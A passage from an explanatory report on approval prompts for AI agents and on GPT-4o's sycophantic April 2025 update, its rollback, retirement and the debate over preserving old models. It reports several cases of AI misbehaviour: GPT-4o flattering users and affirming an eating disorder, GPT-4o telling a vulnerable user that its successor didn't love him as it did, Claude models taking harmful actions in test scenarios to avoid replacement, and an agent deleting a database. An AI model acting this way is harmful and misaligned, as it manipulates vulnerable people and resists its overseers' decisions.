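where *g* is the share of them that the rule brings to a person and *r* is the share that the person rejects. With *r* at about 60%, as in the experiment, a rule that pauses 29 of 29 harmful actions stops 60% of them, and a rule that pauses 18 stops 37%. But if the stricter rule asked so often that *r* fell to 30%, it would stop only 30% and do worse than the looser one. These figures combine two unrelated studies, so they only illustrate the trade-off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a model of a reviewer who grows tired, though it includes no experiment with people.

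The stricter rule in the replay added only nine requests to 1,895, so it would hardly have made anyone more tired. The total may still be too high, since someone who supervises 40 runs a day would get about 63 requests.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

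Approval prompts might help more if they showed whether the user could recover from the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, so that people can save their attention for actions they can't undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction, flagging careless approvals and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on finishing a project on time is a poor judge of whether the agent should skip a test.

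According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), many commercial agents offer a second AI model as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users may have little control over its decisions. People can also watch an agent and step in. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often, according to an Anthropic study cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Interrupting works when an agent is slowly rewriting a report, but PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, which left little time to step in.

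Approval also takes time. Fokou's system refuses a request if nobody answers within five minutes, which is safe, but an agent working overnight may stop at its first request.

### When asking is worth it

Asking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

*r* × *p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *H* is the harm that would remain after any undo, and *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in 500 actions, a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, and each request costs $1 of the reviewer's time.

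| Action | Harm left after undo | Harm prevented per request | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file with a saved copy | $20 | $0.02 | No |
| E-mail a client | $2,000 | $2.40 | Yes |
| E-mail a client, with a tired reviewer who catches 20% | $2,000 | $0.80 | No |

A tired reviewer's approval doesn't make the e-mail safer. If approval requests are no longer worth reading, the owner should reduce *p* or *H* in another way, such as removing the agent's ability to write to clients. The owner could also hold e-mails for an hour before sending them, as Gray's rule suggests. During that hour, a mistake is as easy to undo as an edit to a private file, if someone checks the outbox.

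These estimates support undoing actions afterwards when they affect private, copied data, and approving disclosures and large payments beforehand. They are of little use for actions in between, because nobody has good figures for *H* after a failed or partial undo.

### A trial to compare them

A fair trial would randomly assign office teams to one of two versions of the same agent. The first would ask for approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. The second would act without asking but save copies, hold e-mails for an hour, stay under a spending limit and show each user a daily list of its actions.

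Real harm is too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. If one task in 1,000 ended in lasting harm, researchers would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to detect a reduction by half. They could instead plant mistakes, for example by addressing an e-mail to the wrong client and diverting it to a test address before it left the company. If one group let 10% of planted mistakes through and the other 5%, researchers would need about 430 planted mistakes in each group to detect the difference, or somewhat more because each person's decisions tend to be similar.

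The researchers should count the harm that remained after all repairs, any colleagues' work that the repairs erased, the tasks completed and the time people spent. If people still rejected most planted mistakes after two months, the case for approval would be strong. If they had started approving nearly everything while the other group caught its mistakes in the daily list, undo would be the better choice for the actions in the trial. A one-week trial would probably favour approval too much, because people read the first few requests most carefully.

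## GPT-4o: an update reversed, a retirement reversed and a final retirement

When an AI model runs on a company's servers, only the company can bring back an earlier version. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, replaced the model, brought it back for paying users and then retired it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 641 days between GPT-4o's launch and its retirement from ChatGPT. It was the default model for the first 451.

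### How the April 2025 update went wrong

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes them. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI scores each one on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users. Further training makes high-scoring replies more common.

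For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell paintings, and the model writes one frank reply and one flattering reply. The main signal scores the frank reply higher, but users prefer the flattering one.

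| Reply | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Score if thumbs count for 20% | Score if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for half the score, the flattering reply scores highest, and training makes similar replies more common. The resulting model praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

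Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none measured flattery. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call".

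A staged rollout can catch faults that make people complain, such as a crash or a broken search box, but GPT‑4o's sycophancy led people to click the thumbs-up button. OpenAI used those clicks both to train the model and to judge the trial, so behaviour encouraged in training was likely to look good in the trial. A user might also enjoy the model's encouragement at first and regret it later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

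OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the trial results look good.

### How quickly OpenAI rolled it back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system instructions*, text that it gives the model with each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

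OpenAI therefore used both methods that engineers argue about, repair and rollback. It first gave the model new instructions, a small repair it could make quickly without replacing the model, and then rolled back the update once it had time to do so carefully. By Tuesday, ChatGPT users had the earlier version of GPT-4o again.

The rollback could not undo advice the model had already given. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 100 million of them used the faulty version and one in 100,000 made a harmful decision because of it, that would be 1,000 people.

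OpenAI could have taken a compensating action, such as putting a notice in every conversation from those days saying that the replies might have been too agreeable. It doesn't mention doing anything like this in either of the two explanations it published, and a person who had stopped taking a medicine on ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read them. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to distrust the replies they got that weekend.

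### What a model version consists of

OpenAI's rollback restored GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn text into a reply. In a chat product, the reply also depends on other parts:

| Part | What it does | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text the model receives into a reply | The company, with each update |
| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave | The company, at any time |
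| Router | Chooses which model answers a message | The company, sometimes in the middle of a conversation |
| Memory | Gives the model facts from the user's earlier conversations | ChatGPT and the user, as they talk |

The current conversation matters too, because the model reads the earlier messages before it writes the next one. Once the router has chosen a model,

reply = model(weights, instructions, memory, conversation so far).

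Restoring the first item brings back the old experience only if the others are the same as before or make no noticeable difference.

Suppose a woman is writing a novel with GPT-4o's help. On 26 April the flattering version tells her that the manuscript is ready for publishers, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. Three days later ChatGPT is using the old weights again, but the model's input still includes the memory that the book is finished. If she asks what to do next, the old version may suggest looking for an agent, though a week earlier it would have suggested rewriting the ending. It works as designed, but it is using state that the new version left behind, much like version 1 in McKinley's example of the letter x.

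OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that this happened in general. The company doesn't mention clearing the memories saved during those days. Users' clicks from that weekend may also have remained after the rollback. If OpenAI later trained on them without excluding clicks on the faulty version's replies, it would have rewarded the same flattery again.

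The system instructions could also differ after the rollback. OpenAI said in its first account that it was refining them to steer the model away from flattery. That was presumably an improvement, but users may then have had April's earlier weights with instructions never used with them before.

Users can't easily check any of this. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different replies even if nothing has changed. The novelist can't tell from one cold reply whether OpenAI has altered the weights, the instructions or the router, or whether the reply was cold by chance.

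### Replaced by GPT-5 and brought back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users filled an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with requests for the old model, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had spent a lot of time building their work around GPT-4o's particular habits and objected to losing it without notice. Altman soon said that subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, could still choose GPT-4o, and it was back within days. He said OpenAI would watch how many subscribers used it before deciding how long to keep it.

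This reversal was technically easier than April's because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers, who reach its models through the *API*, a connection that lets their programs send text to a model and receive replies. OpenAI only had to offer the model to ChatGPT users again.

But the return didn't restore the situation of 6 August. GPT-4o had been the default for everyone, and it came back only as an option for paying users, who had to select it by hand. A later petition complained that ChatGPT kept switching them to GPT-5.

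Subscribers who selected GPT-4o could use its weights again, but OpenAI soon changed the router. On 2 September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before replying, whichever model the user had selected. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 in the middle of a chat about sensitive or emotional topics.

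Turley described the switching as a safety measure. It may well have protected some people in distress, and GPT-4o still answered ordinary questions. But many of the people who had asked for GPT-4o's return valued how it talked about feelings, and those conversations were the most likely to be switched to another model. If the novelist was working on a scene about a widow's grief, she might have received half of it from GPT-4o and the rest from GPT-5.

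People then started new petitions asking OpenAI to stop presenting other models' replies as GPT-4o's. In August, the complaint had been that the model had disappeared from the menu.

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days.

OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since made its newer models warmer and their tone adjustable. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day.

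Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it, because OpenAI divided by all users and most didn't have the option. If 5% of daily users had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority. The automatic switching to GPT-5 may have lowered the figure further, as the petitioners argued, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

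OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In the April rollback, by contrast, OpenAI restored the earlier weights and left users' data unchanged. The novelist kept her conversations and memories, but a different model now read them. It could look up what the characters had done in chapter three, but wouldn't necessarily continue in the same voice.

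Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026, but only in *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular job, such as answering employees' questions about holidays. This gave them seven more weeks to test a replacement. After the deadline, OpenAI automatically moved their custom GPTs to the closest newer model, so a company's holiday assistant would keep answering even if nobody had checked its new answers.

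OpenAI had named GPT-4o's replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as the models that its users' feedback had shaped, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. A user who had moved to GPT-5.1 in February and adjusted its tone would have had to start again within a month. In May the company retired two more older models from ChatGPT, o3 and GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

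### The snapshot that never came

GPT-4o remained available through the API after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. Someone who missed the model could in principle have kept talking to it through a small program, either their own or somebody else's. But developers could not get a fixed copy of the version that ChatGPT users had known.

OpenAI offers models to developers under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to a fixed snapshot. A *moving label*, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, refers to whatever version ChatGPT is using at the time, so a developer's program can start behaving differently even if the developer has changed nothing. The programmer Simon Willison warned that this made the label risky to build software on (Willison (2025)).

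A shop that used chatgpt-4o-latest for customer service in April 2025 would presumably have received the flattering update. Its assistant might have begun agreeing with angry customers that the shop had treated them terribly. The shop would also have received the rollback automatically. A shop that used the November 2024 snapshot would have avoided both changes but missed any improvements.

On 27 March 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and offered the new version to developers under the moving label. It planned to release a dated snapshot "in the coming weeks", according to its announcement, copied in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). In August 2026, Wu found that no such snapshot existed and that the most recent one still dated from November 2024.

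OpenAI then closed the moving label four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After 17 February 2026, ordinary developers could no longer reach the 2025 versions, and in ChatGPT only the custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers still ran GPT-4o, until 3 April. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcement for ChatGPT and, for the API, from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later copy of the same page:

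| Way to reach GPT-4o | Type | Notice given | Shutdown date | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for individual subscribers | Chosen from a menu | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Moving label | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

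At the start of December 2026, developers could therefore still use two snapshots from 2024. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December, still listed the January shutdown. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model two generations newer, as the replacement.

OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It gave three months' notice for the last two snapshots, and its page gives no reason. On 30 October someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The two snapshots look like ordinary dated models, so the complaint seems fair unless OpenAI classes them as something else.

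Developers who have *fine-tuned* one of these snapshots (trained it further on their own examples) lose their version on the same day. OpenAI says some may be able to keep using theirs after the shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask its sales team. This option might suit a large company, but probably not an individual writer.

Even before the shutdown, an old snapshot doesn't bring back the old ChatGPT, because the developer has to write the system instructions, supply the memories and build the page where people type. The developer then controls everything except the weights and knows when something has changed. For a program that must behave the same way every day, such as one that sorts insurance claims, a snapshot is better than a label that can move to a newer version. It gives the developer time to compare the replacement with the old model on real claims before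 switching.

OpenAI still offers moving labels. When it closed chatgpt-4o-latest, it recommended another, gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which it shut down in July 2026. The current label, chat-latest, moved to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI now advises developers to use its named models for live products and chat-latest for testing.

### Weights that a developer cannot recall

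Some companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. A person who has the weights can run the model on their own computer or a rented server, with instructions and memories of their choice. The company can remove the weights from its website and stop supporting the model, but it can't delete copies that other people have saved.

If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights in March 2025, users could have kept using the model after its retirement from ChatGPT, for as long as they or a company they paid were willing to run it. Many would have needed such a company, because large models usually require servers that cost far more than a home computer. Users would also have had to replace ChatGPT's own instructions and memory features, which aren't part of the weights.

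Nobody can roll back the release of a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI could return all ChatGPT users to the earlier version in about a day because the model ran only on its servers. If it had published the flattering version's weights, each developer who had downloaded them would have had to replace their own copy. Some would never have heard about the fault, and others might have preferred the flattery because it kept their customers talking. A PC can refuse an old boot manager if its firmware has a counter, but a file of weights runs on any suitable computer, and the company that released it has no comparable way to block an old version.

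Supporters of GPT-4o have asked for the weights since February 2026. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called on OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under a licence that lets anyone use it. In October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models while keeping its training data and methods secret.

The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. Retiring a model ends access to it but doesn't require deleting the weights, so if OpenAI has kept a copy, it could still reverse the February retirement, as it reversed the one in August. OpenAI had not replied to the campaign by October 2026, according to ITHome.

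## Whether old model versions should stay available

People disagree about whether OpenAI should bring GPT-4o back. Much of the argument is about how people adapt to a particular version. They learn where it makes mistakes, write prompts that suit it and build workflows around its replies. Some also become attached to it. A replacement can disrupt all of this even if it is better on average.

### When a more accurate model makes a team worse

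Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measured the first kind of adaptation in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled boxes as defective or not. Workers who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could use a perfect tool instead, but earned nothing for that box. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Workers made money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong.

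Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every box that was both blue and square. Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made only mistakes that the old one had also made, and the workers' scores improved. For another group, it made some new mistakes, and those workers scored lower than workers who got no update.

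A new model version can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old one got right. For example, among 100 boxes that include 20 blue squares and 15 red circles, the old version might get only the blue squares wrong and the new one only the red circles.

| Situation | Boxes Marvin gets wrong | Boxes the worker checks | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, worker knows it well | 20 blue squares | Blue squares | $3.20 |
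| New version, worker hasn't noticed | 15 red circles | Blue squares | $0.20 |
| New version, worker has adapted | 15 red circles | Red circles | $3.40 |
| Old version restored, worker hasn't noticed | 20 blue squares | Red circles | –$0.60 |

A worker who adapts to the new version earns 20 cents more per 100 boxes than before. But if adapting takes 100 boxes, the worker loses $3.00 in the meantime and needs another 1,500 boxes to earn it back. The last row shows a rollback, where the worker loses money because they have learned to trust Marvin on blue squares, which the old version gets wrong.

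Bansal and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a doctor has learned over a year that an AI's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is more accurate overall, at 98% instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. In one of the researchers' tests, a model for predicting deaths in hospital became more accurate after training on more data, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right. Developers can add a penalty for new mistakes during training. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, while one strong enough to prevent most new mistakes reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes fitting the penalty to each user's experience. This improved the trade-off by about 4% for some users in one test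 and about 60% for another.

### What dependent businesses have to redo

A travel company that answers customers' letters with an AI model might have 30 prompts, each adjusted until the replies were right. When the model's maker retires it, the company has to test all 30 on the replacement and rewrite the ones that no longer work. At three hours a prompt, that takes 90 hours, and it may recur every year. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, was available on its maker's own service from 5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

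The replacement may also reject requests from a program that worked before. Many developers used to set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its word choice is, but Anthropic's newer models return an error if a program changes that setting. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and a company that has set the temperature for that model has to remove the setting before the recommended replacement will respond.

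Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It gave 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026. That may be enough for the travel company. A hospital whose safety committee must approve each change could easily need longer.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, considers what a developer should do if it learns after release that a model is dangerous. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, plan their response beforehand and establish with business customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. Agreeing this early matters because a sudden withdrawal hurts people who have done nothing wrong. If 5,000 companies have built products on a model, withdrawing it within the hour breaks those products, which gives the developer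 a reason to hesitate. Customers can reduce the damage by keeping a second model tested and ready, but they then pay to test a model they may never use.

### What GPT-4o's supporters wrote

Researchers know much less about people who use a chatbot for themselves. Most of the evidence comes from posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's first removal. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around GPT-4o's creative suggestions. About 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

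Lai also found that 16 (52%) of the 31 posts that described the change in terms like "forced" or "imposed" made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. The difference may partly reflect vocabulary, since a person who writes "forced" is already complaining about a lack of choice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) uses this result to claim that a user whose agency OpenAI violates is "twice as likely to join the collective resistance". Lai's data can't show this, because everyone in the sample was already posting under the campaign's hashtag.

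Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
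| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social values, such as accessibility | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

The demands were less sentimental than the reasons people gave. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 42% asked for access to the model. Fewer than 4% asked for long-term preservation, for example through published weights, and about 1% asked for compensation.

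The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only how it sorted the reasons, and only on 200 posts. One person and five AI models agreed reasonably well on the reasons in those posts. The figures for demands are therefore less certain.

Attachment also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days after the August removal. It found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito suggests that Japanese culture puts more weight on relationships. The gap is too large to be chance, but 150 posts can't establish that explanation. Naito's 38% is also well above the 27% Lai found in English posts from the same week. The two studies used different search terms and definitions, which probably explains the difference between their figures at least as much as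 users' feelings do.

None of these percentages applies to GPT-4o's users in general. For example, if 50 of 1,000 users are strongly attached, and half of them post about the loss while 2% of the other 950 do, then 25 of the 44 people posting are attached. That is 57% of the people posting but only 5% of users. Frequent posters skew the results further, since the accounts in Wu's collection wrote almost ten posts each.

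The studies do show that the reaction was real and had precedents. Jaime Banks (2024) studied users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. According to Lai's summary, some users described the closure as a deletion and others as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. GPT-4o's supporters rarely wrote about moving elsewhere. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

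### Whether newer models are less empathetic

A common complaint was that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the next generation. Another AI system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

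| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman consider this result the most critical for safety. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that it should have left to a doctor.

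These results don't prove that users imagined the change. The empathy scores are all close to the top of the scale, so a difference would be hard to detect. Most subscribers didn't move to GPT-5-mini, and the researchers tested GPT-4o through the API, which may not have provided the version that ChatGPT users knew. The first author's company sells the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared the system's scores with those of human experts.

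Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that people remember its best moments. That is plausible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and it has no comparable following. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to fewer people having chatted with o4-mini.

### The case for keeping old models

Supporters of keeping old models can point out that a replacement may be better on average but worse for a particular person. The travel company cares about its 30 prompts, and a novelist may care about one voice. Wu argues that average performance hides these losses, and that the people who bear them have no say in the decision. Large customers can often negotiate access. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations can switch on some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Individual subscribers can usually use only the models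 in the menu.

Supporters also argue that OpenAI broke its word. After the protests of August 2025, Altman said the company would give "plenty of notice" before retiring GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. Individual subscribers got 15 days' notice. The campaign says some people had renewed their subscriptions because of such assurances. The complaint is hard to answer because two weeks is little time to replace something a person uses every day for work.

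For some users, losing GPT-4o was more serious than an inconvenience. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Campaigners describe the model as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people. In their survey of 604 users, 75% said GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people, and 47% of those who used it as an accessibility aid said their therapists approved.

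The survey is weak evidence of benefit because the campaign ran it, people who disliked GPT-4o had little reason to answer, and there was no comparison group. The press release nevertheless compares the improvement in users' lives with the effect of antidepressants. Still, the respondents are real people, and OpenAI has published no better evidence about them.

Anthropic has retired many models, and its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists further disadvantages of doing so. Researchers lose the chance to study old models alongside new ones. Retirement may also create a safety risk, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Most speculatively, the company says, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

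### The case for retiring them

The companies' main argument for retiring old models is cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* adds that each extra model needs its own support, evaluation and safety monitoring. OpenAI said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

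The strength of this argument depends on how many people still want the model. If keeping a model available cost, for example, $6 million a year regardless of use, that would be $60 per user with 100,000 users and $3,000 per user with 2,000. A subscriber paying $20 a month contributes $240 a year. At that hypothetical cost, GPT-4o would have paid for itself if about 100,000 people still chose it each day, as Fortune estimated. The real cost could be far higher, but OpenAI hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell whether 100,000 users were too few.

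Safety is a stronger argument for retiring a model, if the facts support it. According to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. Shortly before GPT-4o was retired, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person.

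By June 2026 the California proceeding had at least 18 related cases, and Florida had become the first US state to sue OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, also sued that month. Her complaint alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company.

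These are allegations, and none of the reports mentions a court ruling on whether the chatbot caused the harm. The cases may not all concern GPT-4o alone. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, so some of Carrier's messages may have gone to an earlier model.

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. This can't show that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for more than a year and would be expected to appear in most cases even if every model were equally risky. Direct comparisons are better evidence, such as Keeman and Keeman's, where GPT-4o was worse at recognising a crisis.

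OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the safety argument well. Its announcement gave low use as the reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the company still offered the model to developers and some business customers afterwards. Keeping it in ChatGPT for another 15 days is hard to justify if it was dangerous to vulnerable people, and the company could have waited months if it was merely unpopular. OpenAI may have had both reasons and compromised, but users who heard only about low use couldn't judge the safety concern, which mattered more.

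### Attachment as a reason to retire a model

Some people see users' attachment to a model as a reason to withdraw it. Naito argues that once many users regard a chatbot as a companion, they experience any safety change as the loss of a friend, which makes the change harder for the company to make. Wu reports that in a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion app, relationships generally formed gradually through continued use. A company that waits a year to correct a fault may therefore face much more resistance than one that acts in the first month.

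A lawsuit over the death of 40-year-old Austin Gordon illustrates the worry about restoring old models. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Gordon stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Transcripts in the suit show his relief when GPT-4o returned. The model replied that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 didn't love him as it did. Gordon later killed himself. If the transcripts are accurate, the model was encouraging a vulnerable person not to leave it, and OpenAI restored that influence when it brought GPT-4o back in August.

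Many supporters reject this reasoning. About 13% of the posts that made demands in Wu's collection objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded. The objection has some force, because people also become attached to things that do them good, and a model nobody would miss probably isn't much use. Attachment makes it more urgent to withdraw a harmful model, but it doesn't show that the model is harmful.

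Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available partly because many users loved it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also says Opus 3 was its best-behaved model when it came out in March 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the subject of lawsuits, so the two companies could agree about users' attachment and still reach opposite decisions.

### Measures short of keeping everything

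Longer notice is the easiest concession, and it mostly helps people who have work to move. OpenAI has since given more notice. When it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026, it allowed 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Naito proposes keeping old and new models available to everyone for short periods, which would let people compare them and say goodbye. One user quoted by Lai regretted not having had the chance. The drawback is that a model with a safety fault stays in use for longer, so a company that suspects a serious fault should say so and act quickly.

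Fixed snapshots help businesses more than they help ChatGPT users, who never got a snapshot of the GPT-4o they knew. Even a business that uses one will still have to do the 90 hours of testing when the model's maker retires that snapshot too.

OpenAI offered personality settings as a substitute for GPT-4o's manner, letting users choose a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings may satisfy someone who disliked a brusque reply, but they can't satisfy a person who believes that Rui existed only in GPT-4o. They also don't fix prompts that relied on the old model's habits.

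Giving only researchers access to an old version costs much less than keeping it available to everyone, because a few hundred people need far less capacity than a hundred thousand. They could then repeat tests like Keeman and Keeman's on the version people used. Limiting access to researchers also avoids most of the danger to vulnerable users, though it does nothing for people who miss the model.

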